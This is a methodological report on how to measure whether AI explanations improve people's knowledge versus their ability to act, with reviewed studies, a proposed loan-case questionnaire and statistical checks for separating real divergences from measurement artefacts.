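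### Better test scores without higher ratings

The interviews by Xuan and colleagues showed that extra explanations don't reliably correct a misreading. One participant ranked the features by importance from the curves described above, which don't show importance. When a feature importance chart seemed to agree with the ranking, the participant took this as confirmation that the curves could be read that way. The researchers therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that first says why the explanation on the screen can't answer a question and then adds one that can.

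The online study had 316 participants. Half saw feature importance charts and the other half saw curves. The researchers randomly divided each half into three groups. The first group got the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second could also ask questions of a limited version of the chatbot, which gave the reason but no further explanation. The third used the full Navigator. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each.

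The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The type of explanation shown contained the answers to four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of correct responses to those six.

| Explanation on display | Explanation only | Chatbot gives the reason | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
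| Feature importance chart | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With the full Navigator, the chatbot groups also did better on the four questions that did have answers, by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation. If they had simply learned to tick "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on these questions. Extra time may explain part of their advantage, since they took about 16 minutes over the study and the other groups about 10, but it can't explain the gap between the two chatbot groups, which took almost equally long.

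After the test, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation was easy to understand. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly, even though recognition of the limits had more than doubled for the charts and almost quadrupled for the curves.

The wording of the item may explain much of the divergence. All three groups rated the same explanation, and people who have learned what it lacks have no obvious reason to call it easier. The gain might have shown up in an item about people's own understanding. When the researchers asked the two chatbot groups whether the chatbot had helped them understand the explanation better, the full Navigator got higher ratings, in line with the test. A third item asked whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed. For the feature importance chart, the group that learned only what was missing gave lower ratings on this item than the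 group that had no chatbot. Researchers who used just one of these items could have reported no effect, a benefit or a harm, depending on which one they chose.

### Higher ratings without better test scores

The reverse happened in Gebellí and colleagues' study in the rehabilitation unit of a care centre. For five weeks, a robot patrolled the patients' rooms and sent alerts to the nursing staff's phones. It was meant to detect falls, patients standing alone and closed doors that should have been open. Thirty-one staff members filled in 105 questionnaires between them, before and after an introductory tutorial and then once a week. Because of shifts and holidays, only about 15 people took part in each round.

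The questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions, including one about how the robot detects a closed door. Each had five options. After each answer, people rated how sure they were of it from 1 to 7. The researchers converted both test scores and ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Because a 0.4 on the test doesn't mean the same as a 0.4 on the rating, it is useful to compare how the two change, not their values.

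They also separated the questions by whether people had had any chance to learn the answer. Nineteen people answered both just before and just after the tutorial, with these average results:

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Covered in the tutorial: test score | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Covered in the tutorial: self-rating | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Not covered: test score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
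| Not covered: self-rating | 0.16 | 0.41 |

On the topics the tutorial covered, test scores and self-ratings both rose. On the other topics, people became much surer of their answers, but their test scores stayed close to 0.2, the score expected from guessing, and the small rise could easily be due to chance.

Use of the robot had a similar effect. In the 67 questionnaires from the weeks after the tutorial, people who had spent more hours logged in to the robot's app were surer of their answers, both about features they could have learned about (a correlation of 0.62) and about features they could not (0.30). Their test scores were not significantly better on the features they could have learned about (0.10) and were worse on the others (−0.40). The researchers explain the negative correlation by suggesting that some of the robot's behaviour was counterintuitive and that nothing the staff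 saw corrected their assumptions. The number of weeks staff had worked alongside the robot, with or without using the app, had no significant effect on either measure.

The correlations look more certain than they are because they treat 67 questionnaires as if they came from 67 people, although many came from the same people. The rise in the test score on what the tutorial covered may reflect a single fact that people had learned. As printed in the paper, the two questions behind that score are almost identical, since both ask what happens when someone presses the "I handle it" button. The finding on topics outside the tutorial is more reliable because it draws on four different questions and compares the same people before and after.

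The staff also reported where their answers came from. Throughout the five weeks, they often gave "I guess it" as the source of answers they were moderately sure of. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that as people grew used to the robot, they became more confident about everything related to it, including things they had only imagined. If so, self-ratings from experienced users partly measure familiarity, and researchers who compare them with newcomers' ratings may mistake that familiarity for understanding.

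## Measuring whether people feel able to act

Researchers can test enabledness or ask people to rate it, as they can with comprehension, but the tools are much less developed. The one detailed test is for a board game. To measure perceived enabledness, researchers have to borrow from questionnaires made for other purposes, and many of these mix ability with knowledge, satisfaction and trust.

### Testing enabledness with a board game

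In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire about the board game Quarto to measure the two types of understanding that Buschmeier and colleagues described. The game has 16 pieces, each of which is tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. Players take turns to place a piece on a four-by-four board, but their opponent chooses the piece. Whoever completes a line of four pieces with a shared property wins.

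Of the questionnaire's 34 items, 31 measure understanding.

| Part | Items | Content | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension: architecture | 13 | Pieces, board and rules | Agree or disagree with a statement |
| Comprehension: relevance | 12 | Strategy, goals and the point of the design | Agree or disagree with a statement |
| Enabledness | 6 | What to do in a pictured game situation | Choose from 3 to 8 options |

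Of the other three items, one checks whether people are paying attention and two match up questionnaires from the same person.

In an invented example, an enabledness item might show three tall pieces in a row beside an empty square and ask which piece to hand to the opponent. Anyone who hands over a tall piece loses. A person could correctly agree that a row of four pieces with a shared property wins the game and still miss this threat.

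The two scores are hard to compare directly because the formats differ. Someone who guesses will get about half of the agree/disagree statements right, but only between an eighth and a third of the scenarios. A score of 50% therefore suggests that a person learned nothing if it comes from the statements, but something if it comes from the scenarios.

Terfloth's team based the items on interviews and then ran two rounds of exploratory factor analysis, with 157 and 134 people, to find groups of items that people tend to get right or wrong together. The researchers expected architecture and relevance items to form separate groups, but the two kinds mixed both times. A confirmatory analysis, which checks a grouping chosen in advance, produced no usable solution among the 104 people in their later experiment. They therefore combined the 25 statements into one comprehension score.

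The mixing is unsurprising for a game, where a rule is often also the basis of a strategy. When the team sorted what people said while explaining Quarto, they used the remark that you choose your opponent's piece as an example of relevance, though it also states a rule. The result concerns only the two halves of comprehension and does not show that the six scenarios form a separate group.

### How reliable the scores are

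Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from how strongly the items in a scale go together. For a scale with *M* items,

α = *M* / (*M* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who get one item right also tend to get the others right, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. Researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.7. Terfloth and colleagues found 0.65 for comprehension and 0.49 for enabledness, so about half of the variation in enabledness scores may be measurement error.

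They attribute the modest values to the variety of the items and to ceiling effects. After a good explanation, most people get the easy items right, so those items do little to distinguish between people.

The enabledness part is also short, and alpha rises with length. The standard formula for estimating alpha at a different test length assumes that new items behave like the existing ones. For a comprehension test cut from 25 statements to six, the formula gives an alpha of only about 0.31, well below the 0.49 of the six scenarios. The scenarios are therefore more consistent with each other than the statements are. The obvious improvement is to write more scenarios, preferably harder ones. By the same formula, about 15 would raise alpha to 0.7.

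A high alpha can also be misleading. When Terfloth and colleagues put back two participants who had failed the attention check, alpha rose from 0.60 to 0.80. The researchers suspect that these two had answered in a pattern without reading. Most other participants scored near the top, so two people who got many items wrong could have been enough to make the items look closely related.

### Rating one's own ability

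No published scale appears to be called "perceived enabledness", and the published enabledness scores come from tests. For example, Fichtel and colleagues adapted earlier work by Terfloth and Schaffer to test both comprehension and enabledness. They also asked people to rate their comprehension but not their enabledness, so one of the four cells in the loan table is empty. The model by Buschmeier and colleagues doesn't cover how able people feel, which makes the omission understandable.

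The closest established concept is self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a specific action. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who developed the concept, explains how to measure it in his *Guide for Constructing Self-Efficacy Scales* (2006). Each item should name a specific act and have people rate how confident they are that they can do it now, for instance from 0 to 100. The acts should vary in difficulty, since everyone will feel confident about an easy one. Items should also ask what people *can* do rather than what they *will* do, because the latter depends on intention. For example, Ben may be sure that he could get the loan next year but not want to deal with that bank again.

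Self-efficacy ratings are useful even when they are inaccurate. Carolus, Koch and colleagues (2023) justify using self-ratings in *MAILS*, an AI literacy questionnaire, by citing the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people's belief that they can do something makes them more likely to intend to do it and also influences their behaviour directly. A test of ability alone would not reveal either effect.

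People taking MAILS rate their abilities, such as "I can develop new AI applications," from 0 (hardly or not at all present) to 10 (almost perfect). Carolus and colleagues gave 68 such items to 300 German-speaking adults and grouped the items by factor analysis. The "AI literacy" group covered using, understanding and detecting AI, and thinking about its ethics. The "AI self-efficacy" group covered solving problems with AI and keeping up with new developments.

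The literacy and self-efficacy factors correlated at 0.93, so people who rated themselves highly on one nearly always did so on the other. This suggests that broad self-ratings of knowledge and ability may be very hard to separate. But the literacy factor includes the ability to use AI, so it doesn't measure knowledge alone. The items on creating AI had weaker correlations, 0.49 with literacy and 0.63 with self-efficacy. Many people who feel comfortable with AI know that they can't build it. Items about a demanding and clearly defined act may therefore be more likely to separate felt ability from felt knowledge.

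Scales like MAILS are also too general to evaluate a single explanation, as is a scale by Wang and colleagues (2023) that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reprints. One item in the Wang scale reads "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency." Neither Anna's list nor Ben's sentence gives any reason to answer that item differently.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used both a general scale and a specific item. Sixty-one people without a background in AI research spent a session with one of two browser tools that show how language models produce text. They filled in an eight-item scale of general AI self-efficacy before and after the session. The average rose from 3.92 to 4.09 with one tool and fell from 3.94 to 3.84 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The specific item was about being able to "explain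 why a language model produced a particular response" rather than a different one. Ratings on it rose for more users of the first tool than of the second, but this difference was also too uncertain to interpret. The study therefore doesn't settle whether specific items are more sensitive than general scales.

Lincroft and colleagues call their specific item a measure of self-efficacy, which fits Bandura's definition because explaining is an act. In this report's terms, however, it measures self-rated comprehension, as does Fichtel and colleagues' item on explaining sleep stages. Researchers looking for a ready-made measure of perceived enabledness therefore need to check which act follows "I can" in an item's wording.

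Questionnaires on perceived competence also come close to measuring perceived enabledness. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports an experiment in which people recommended physical exercises with help from an AI, then rated statements adapted from the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, a psychological questionnaire. The statement "I believe I am skilled at suggesting suitable exercises for different individuals" would work well as an item on perceived enabledness. Other statements are about the completed task, such as "After working at this task for a while, I felt pretty competent." A person could agree with that because the AI did most of the work, and still doubt that she could manage alone. Loan applicants who have just read a notice couldn't answer it, because they have not yet done anything.

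### Rating the explanation instead of oneself

Some studies assess whether an explanation is actionable, meaning roughly that it tells people what they can do. This judgement about the explanation can differ from how able the person feels to act on it. In *Show Me How*, Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert (2025) give the example of software that advises an 80-year-old with heart disease to take up intensive outdoor running to lower his risk of diabetes. He might well agree that the advice is clear about what to do but rate his own ability to follow it as zero.

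Health education has separated knowledge from action for longer than research on AI explanations has. The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), which Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach published in 2014, gives leaflets and videos for patients separate scores for understandability and actionability. Understandability reflects whether people with different backgrounds could take in the main messages and explain them. Actionability reflects whether they could work out what to do, and depends on features such as whether the material names at least one action and breaks it into steps. A leaflet that describes high blood pressure accurately but never mentions salt, exercise or tablets can score well on understandability and badly on actionability.

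Raters, such as health professionals choosing a leaflet, use PEMAT to assess the material. They do not test patients or ask patients to rate themselves. Raters could assess the loan notices in the same way without recruiting any applicants. Anna's list would score poorly on actionability because it names no action. Ben's sentence at least implies an action, though it gives no steps. This check would take little effort and could eliminate bad notices early, but raters can only predict how applicants will respond.

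XAI has a similar tool in *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions that researchers can use to judge the quality of an explanation they did not create. One asks whether the explanation is actionable, meaning that "it helps me know how to use" the software. That meaning is narrower than the one in *Show Me How*, where an actionable explanation helps people get a different result from the system. The bank uses the software and Anna wants a loan, so an explanation could be actionable for the loan officer and useless to her, or the other way round.

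### Common scales that mix knowledge and ability

Hoffman and colleagues also created the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, on which users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with each statement. The 2023 article lists seven statements, although other researchers count eight or nine. The table groups the seven by what they measure.

| Item (shortened) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| I know how the tool works | Comprehension |
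| The explanation shows me how accurate the tool is | Comprehension |
| The explanation tells me how to use the tool | Ability |
| The explanation is useful to my goals | Neither clearly: the goal may be to act or just to understand |
| The explanation is satisfying | Neither |
| The explanation has sufficient detail | Neither |
| The explanation seems complete | Neither |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. By that definition the scale should measure self-rated comprehension, yet only two of its seven items measure it directly. Only one item covers ability, so a change in it is hard to notice in the average of all seven. If an explanation raised that item by two full points and left the others alone, the average would rise by less than 0.3. A gain in comprehension could also offset a loss in felt ability, leaving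 the average unchanged.

In *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure the quality of people's experience across a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation with a chatbot. They collected 40 items, mostly from earlier scales, merged those that overlapped, and asked 13 XAI experts which were relevant. Eighteen items remained, grouped into learning, utility, fulfilment and engagement.

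At first sight, learning might stand for comprehension and utility for ability. Several items show why they can't.

| XEQ item | Group in XEQ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "The experience has improved my understanding of how the AI system works." | Learning | Comprehension |
| "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system." | Learning | Neither |
| "I am confident about using the AI system." | Utility | Ability |
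| "The experience helped me make more informed decisions." | Utility | Ability |
| "The information presented was understandable within the requirements of my role." | Utility | Closer to comprehension |
| "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner." | Engagement | Neither |

The definition of learning mixes comprehension with ability, since it refers to developing "knowledge or competence". A researcher who wants to compare the two would have to use individual items instead of the group scores.

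XEQ's statistics look much better than those of the Quarto test. Among 238 people, alpha was 0.96 and the items formed one dominant factor. Wijekoon and colleagues interpret this factor as the overall quality of the experience, but their study design would have made it hard for separate factors to appear. Each person took the role of a student or a welfare applicant and judged either a good conversation or a deliberately bad one. In the bad conversations, the explanations lacked variety and didn't fit the user's questions or level of knowledge, and little encouraged the user to engage. Because these qualities were all made worse together, their ratings would fall together too. A fairer trial would include a conversation that explained the system well but gave no help with what to do next, and another that explained it poorly but did give that help.

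A very high alpha can also mean that people give the same general impression on every item. In the study by Lincroft and colleagues, people rated their ability to explain nine different points about language models. Alpha was 0.95 for these ratings, while the study's 13-item knowledge test had a reliability of 0.76. But 15 of the 61 participants gave all nine points the same rating, so some of the ratings' consistency came from people who did not distinguish between the points. Researchers who choose a questionnaire by its alpha will therefore tend to favour broad self-ratings over tests, even when they need to measure one specific ability.

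### A short scale for the loan case

To measure whether Anna and Ben feel able to act, a researcher could ask them the following eight questions. Each starts with "As things stand now, how confident are you that you ...", and they answer on a five-point scale from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (completely confident).

| | Self-rated comprehension: "... know ..." | Perceived enabledness: "... can ..." |
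|---|---|---|
| 1 | which factor counted most heavily against you? | decide whether to apply again now or wait? |
| 2 | what income would have been enough? | choose a change that would get you the loan? |
| 3 | which information about you the system used? | decide whether you have grounds for a complaint? |
| 4 | whether the system counts how long you have been in your job? | tell whether changing jobs would help or harm your next application? |

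Each column gets its own average. Adding the two together would bring back the problem with the satisfaction scale.

Every question on the right names an act, following Bandura's advice. None uses the phrase "I feel empowered", because applicants might take it to mean that they trust the bank or feel well treated. Explaining is not among the acts, because asking about it would measure comprehension. The questions also avoid "will", so that someone who no longer likes the bank can still say she would know what to do.

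Question 2 uses "choose a change" rather than "make a change" to separate knowing how to act from having the means to act. A separate question about means is worth including, such as "If you needed that income, how confident are you that you could earn it within a year?" Averaging the answer with the others would make an excellent explanation seem to fail with poorer applicants.

The questions are about the applicant and don't mention the explanation. An applicant responding to "The notice told me what to do" may judge how well the bank writes. Leaving out the notice also lets the researcher ask the same questions twice, after the refusal and again after the explanation, so that applicants who already know a lot about credit don't make the explanation look better than it is.

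Both columns use the same opening and the same answers, so a difference between them can't come from the labels. Asking how confident people are also avoids the tendency some people have to agree with any statement. Bandura's 0 to 100 scale allows finer distinctions, but Imperial College London recommends five options for its own questionnaires and warns that a small group may give too few responses to make finer differences meaningful. With four questions, five options still allow 17 different averages.

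The fourth row is a check on the answers, because neither Anna's list nor Ben's sentence shows whether time spent in a job counts. A careful reader should give both questions in that row low ratings. Anna should be surer about the most important factor than about the necessary income, and the opposite should be true for Ben. If most people give all eight questions the same rating, the scale is measuring their general confidence.

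Each question about ability also has a matching test. The earlier tests with the friend on £38,000, the false income figure and the change of employer fit questions 1, 3 and 4. For question 2, applicants can choose between several changes to a file, only one of which leads to approval. The researcher can then compare how confident people are that they can do something with how well they do it.

Participants should fill in both columns of ratings together, before the tests. Lincroft and colleagues asked about self-efficacy before their knowledge test and about understanding after it. This caused no difficulty for their purposes, but a comparison of the two ratings would also reflect any effect the test had on people's confidence.

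These eight questions are only a proposal. Before using them in an experiment, a researcher should ask a few applicants to explain each question in their own words, then check with a larger group whether the answers form two groups. The trial should include explanations like Anna's and Ben's, which help with different things. If the two columns still correlate as strongly as the main factors in MAILS, it would be better to report a single confidence score and use the tests to distinguish knowledge from ability.

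## Separating a real divergence from a measurement artefact

Suppose a study reports that notices like Anna's raised comprehension but left enabledness unchanged. The difference may be real, but it can also appear because the answers to one test are easier to guess or because one scale is too short to register a change. Eight checks catch most of these artefacts. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

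### Comparing like with like

The four measures in the loan table differ in whether they assess knowledge or ability, and in whether they use a test or a self-rating. A gap between two measures is easy to interpret only if they differ in just one of these ways.

| Comparison | What differs | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Tested comprehension and tested enabledness | Knowledge or ability | People know things they can't use, or the reverse |
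| Self-rated comprehension and perceived enabledness | Knowledge or ability | People feel informed but not able, or the reverse |
| Tested and self-rated comprehension | Test or rating | People misjudge what they know |
| Tested and perceived enabledness | Test or rating | People misjudge what they can do |
| Tested comprehension and perceived enabledness | Both | Unclear |
| Self-rated comprehension and tested enabledness | Both | Unclear |

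Suppose an explanation raises tested comprehension by 0.50 standard deviations, tested enabledness by 0.45, self-rated comprehension by 0.15 and perceived enabledness by 0.10. A researcher who measured only tested comprehension and perceived enabledness would find a gap of 0.40 and might conclude that people had learned facts they could not use. Tested enabledness splits that gap in two:

0.50 − 0.10 = (0.50 − 0.45) + (0.45 − 0.10) = 0.05 + 0.35

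Only 0.05 of the gap is between what people knew and what they could do, and the rest is between what they could do and what they felt able to do.

Test results and ratings often differ widely. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using highlights that marked the supposedly decisive part of each curve. Their five ratings of the explanations correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, but at most 0.24 with the accuracy of their predictions. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* cites research on self-control that suggests this may be because people report their usual behavior on questionnaires, while a task records the best they can do on one occasion. High ratings can even go with worse performance. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*,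 people who rated themselves highly at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

To separate knowledge from ability, researchers also need to pair each scenario with a factual question about the same piece of information. In the tests for Anna and Ben, the factual question is about which factor counted most, but the scenario is about how much income is enough. If the factual question had been "What income would have been enough?", Ben would have done better on knowledge too.

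### Correcting for guessing

If *p* is the share of questions a person gets right and *c* is the share that blind guessing would get right, then

corrected score = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Suppose people get 75% on a comprehension test with two options per question and 70% on an enabledness test with four. Corrected for guessing, the scores are (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 50% and (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60%, so the order reverses. Some exams instead deduct 1/(*n* − 1) points for each wrong answer to a question with *n* options, a method described in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*. The two methods give the same result if nobody leaves a question blank.

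According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, the main criticism of the correction is that it assumes people either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can always rule out two of four options, but never knows which of the other two is right, will score about 50%, or 33% after correction. The corrected score implies that she knows a third of the answers, when she actually has partial knowledge of all of them.

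A corrected average can also hide two very different groups. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, people who saw fully correct highlights predicted 69% of the classifications, or 38% after correcting for guessing. But 23 of these 51 people got at least 80% right, while many of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Correcting for guessing matters when researchers compare percentages or percentage-point gains. A rise of 10 percentage points becomes 20 on two-option questions and about 13 on four-option questions. The correction does not change correlations or effects measured in standard deviations, provided all the questions in a test have the same number of options.

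### Allowing for unreliable scores

Random error in one score has nothing to do with random error in another, so it weakens the correlation between them. The highest correlation to expect is

maximum correlation = √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.50, the limit on the correlation between two tests is √0.40 = 0.63, even if both measure exactly the same thing. (For the two scores from the Quarto questionnaire, the limit is about 0.56.) An observed correlation of 0.50 is therefore close to the limit, though it may look like evidence of two loosely related abilities. Dividing the observed correlation by the limit estimates what it would be without measurement error, here 0.50 / 0.63 = 0.79. *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)* (2025) quotes a definition under which two measures count as distinct only if this corrected correlation is low enough.

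The corrected correlation is very uncertain in small studies. With 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of 0.26 to 0.68. After correction, the interval is 0.41 to just over 1, so the measures could be clearly separate or identical.

Unreliability also shrinks effects:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

A difference in test reliability alone can make equal effects look unequal. If an explanation improves both comprehension and enabledness by 0.50 standard deviations, the effect will appear as 0.45 on a test with a reliability of 0.80 and as 0.35 on one with a reliability of 0.50.

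*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that self-ratings correlated with accuracy, at 0.28 to 0.43, when the highlights were fully correct, but that the correlations mostly fell towards zero when the highlights were less accurate. Luck may explain part of this result. On 20 two-option questions, pure guessing produces a standard deviation in accuracy of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11. In the group with the least accurate highlights, the standard deviation was 0.125, so most of the differences between people were probably luck, which no rating could have predicted. But luck can't explain why most of the correlations were also near zero in the group whose highlights were 85% correct, because the standard deviation there was 0.18.

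### Testing the difference itself

Researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. When an explanation has a significant effect on comprehension but not on enabledness, a common mistake is to conclude that it affected them differently without testing the difference between the two effects. Biologists often make this mistake when they ask whether a treatment affects males and females differently. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers had tested that difference only 29% of the time. Most of the others had only compared whether each effect was significant.

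To compare effects on different scales, researchers first put them in the same unit. Kennedy, Kangovi and Mitra (2016), in *Estimating scaled treatment effects with multiple outcomes*, divide the gap between the treatment and control averages by the control group's standard deviation. If the same people took both tests and the two effects, *d*₁ and *d*₂, have about the same standard error (SE, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate), the test is

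*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / (SE × √(2(1 − *r*)))

The difference is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *r* is the correlation between the two measures within each group. In large samples, *r* is roughly the correlation between the two estimated effects, as Pustejovsky (2015) shows in *Correlations between standardized mean differences*. Calculating *r* from all groups' scores combined would be wrong, because the effect of the explanation would then influence it.

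Suppose 100 people get an explanation and 100 do not, so the standard error of each effect is about 0.14. An effect of 0.40 on comprehension is clearly significant (0.40 / 0.14 = 2.8), but an effect of 0.20 on enabledness is not (0.20 / 0.14 = 1.4). If the correlation between the two measures, *r*, is 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the effects is also about 0.14. The difference of 0.20 then has a *z* of 1.4, so the study has not shown a divergence. If *r* is 0.8, the same difference has a *z* of about 2.2 and is significant.

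A divergence is easier to detect when the two measures are closely related, because chance differences between groups, such as a few unusually able people in one group, move both scores in the same direction. These differences largely cancel out when we subtract one effect from the other.

The result still depends on the unit. If people in the control group differ little in enabledness, even a small gain will look large when measured in standard deviations. Kennedy and colleagues offer a version based on medians for heavily skewed scores, but no unit makes a gain in knowledge equivalent to a gain in ability. Effects in opposite directions are more convincing evidence of a real divergence, because changing the unit can't turn a gain into a loss.

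### Leaving room for change

A person who already has full marks can't improve. Suppose five people would score 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 on a six-question test, and an explanation makes each of them able to answer one more question. Since

observed score = the smaller of (true score, maximum score)

their new scores are 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6. The average rises by 0.6 instead of 1. A longer test of the other outcome might register the whole gain, and the study would appear to have found a divergence.

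In a simulation in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, with samples of 50, ceiling effects made a true difference of half a standard deviation appear 14% too small when 10% of scores were at the ceiling and 38% too small when 30% were. When one set of scores was more spread out than the other, the ceiling created a difference where none existed. Tobit models, which treat a top score as "at least this high", removed nearly all the error.

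Researchers should decide in advance how they will check for a ceiling effect. *Robustness of statistical methods* describes a dispute over whether thinking about cleanliness makes people judge wrongdoing less harshly. A replication found no difference, and a critic attributed this to a ceiling effect because so many participants had chosen the highest rating. Other researchers analysed the same data in several ways and disagreed about whether a ceiling effect explained the result.

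Short scales hide change in another way. If one question has a reliability of ρ, then *k* similar questions have a reliability of

*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

The table applies this formula to questions with a reliability of 0.30 each, then uses the earlier formula to show how large a true effect of 0.50 would appear. All figures are invented.

| Questions | Reliability | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
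| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

A study that measured comprehension with 12 questions and enabledness with one would make an explanation look much better at teaching facts than at helping people act.

Ceiling effects and unreliable scales shrink differences but don't normally reverse them. If one explanation scores higher on knowledge and another scores higher on ability, the cause is probably something else, such as questions that cover different content.

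### Two ratings from the same person

Some people agree with nearly everything, and others avoid the ends of a scale. According to *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, these response styles are consistent across questionnaires on different traits and typically make ratings look more closely related than they are. Suppose each of two ratings combines a real judgement, with a variance of 1, and the person's response style, with a variance of *v*. If the real judgements correlate at ρ and are unrelated to response style, the ratings correlate at

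(ρ + *v*) / (1 + *v*)

With ρ = 0.30 and *v* = 0.50, the result is 0.80 / 1.50 = 0.53. Even unrelated judgements would appear to correlate at 0.33.

Response styles matter most when researchers use a high correlation to argue that self-rated comprehension and perceived enabledness are the same. They matter less when researchers measure the effect of an explanation, because random assignment spreads them evenly across groups. Subtracting one of a person's ratings from the other also removes the part the two ratings share.

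A traditional remedy, described in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, is to word some items positively and others negatively, so that agreeing with everything no longer gives a high score. This does little to correct for people who prefer the middle of the scale. Having people rate a few unrelated subjects with the same answer options can help estimate such habits. But these extra ratings also measure general confidence, which may be a real part of feeling able to act, so removing everything they share with the main ratings could remove part of what the main ratings are meant to measure.

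### Finding out whether there are two scales

Factor analysis can help here, but a simpler check compares correlations between items from different scales with correlations between items from the same scale. Researchers call it the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT:

HTMT = average correlation between scales / √(average correlation within scale 1 × average correlation within scale 2)

If the average correlation between items is 0.45 across the two scales, 0.60 within one and 0.50 within the other, the ratio is 0.45 / √0.30 = 0.82. Researchers usually treat values above 0.85 or 0.90 as a sign that two scales measure much the same thing.

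In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate explanations of why software had marked product reviews as fake or genuine. The ratio for understandability and decision support, which come close to self-rated comprehension and perceived enabledness, was 0.95. Both scales had an alpha of at least 0.85, so each would have seemed reliable on its own. A habit of giving the same answer throughout can't fully account for the overlap, because the ratio between either scale and ratings of mental effort was only about a third. The participants apparently did not distinguish between an explanation they understood and one that helped them decide.

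Borderline results need a further test. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) reported a ratio of 0.87 between how humanlike people found an AI translator and how much they trusted it. The researchers fixed the correlation between the two factors at exactly 1, found that the model fitted the answers significantly worse, and concluded that the factors were distinct but closely related. This test rules out only a perfect correlation, and with enough participants it would do so even if the true correlation were 0.97.

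### Showing that there was no effect

A divergence in which one measure changes and the other doesn't requires evidence for the second half of the claim. A non-significant result isn't enough, because it may only mean that the study was too small. In *Equivalence Tests* (2017), Lakens recommends choosing the smallest effect that would matter, Δ, and testing whether the data rule out anything that large in either direction. They do so if the whole of this range, a 90% confidence interval, lies between −Δ and Δ:

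*d* ± 1.645 × SE

Suppose Δ is 0.20 and the estimated effect on enabledness is 0.05. With an SE of 0.07, the range runs from −0.07 to 0.17, and the researchers can say that any effect is too small to matter. With an SE of 0.14, it runs from −0.18 to 0.28, and they can't tell whether there is an effect large enough to matter.

Both outcomes occurred in the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, who chose half a point on a seven-point scale as the smallest difference that mattered. Satisfaction with the AI agent narrowly passed the equivalence test (*p* = 0.048). On statements such as "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better", ratings of the useful and empty explanations were neither significantly different (*p* = 0.091) nor equivalent (*p* = 0.416). It is therefore unclear whether useful explanations also made people feel they understood more.

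### A design that meets all eight checks

A study could randomly assign 1,290 people to three equal groups and ask each person to play four refused loan applicants in turn. The first group learns only that the bank refused each application. The second also gets three facts about each refusal, such as which factor counted most and what income would have been enough. The third gets the same facts plus a worked example, based on a different file, in which someone uses such facts to plan a new application.

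Each of the 12 facts has a factual question and a scenario question that depends on it, both with four options. The two tests therefore cover the same content, have the same length and offer the same chance of guessing correctly. Half the participants take the scenario test first, in case the factual questions give hints. Both tests should be adjusted in a pilot study until fewer than 5% of the people who see the worked example get full marks and each test has a reliability of at least 0.7.

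Before the tests, participants answer the eight confidence questions proposed earlier, adapted to the four applications, with some worded in reverse and a few unrelated ones mixed in. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) asked people to rate their understanding both before and after a test. Repeating the confidence questions after the tests here would show how much the tests change people's confidence, but the main analysis should use the first set of answers. Nobody needs to take a test before reading the explanations, because the group without reasons shows how people score without help. This avoids the problem that led Fichtel and colleagues to test people only after the chat.

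The researchers should publish their plan beforehand, including 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest effect that matters. They should then check whether the ratings form two scales, express each effect in standard deviations of the group without reasons, and compare effects only between the two tests or between the two ratings. They should also report the effects after adjusting for reliability. If the two measures correlate at 0.5, groups of 430 give at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 between two effects. Groups of this size also give about an 80% chance of confirming that an effect is smaller than 0.20 if it is really zero.

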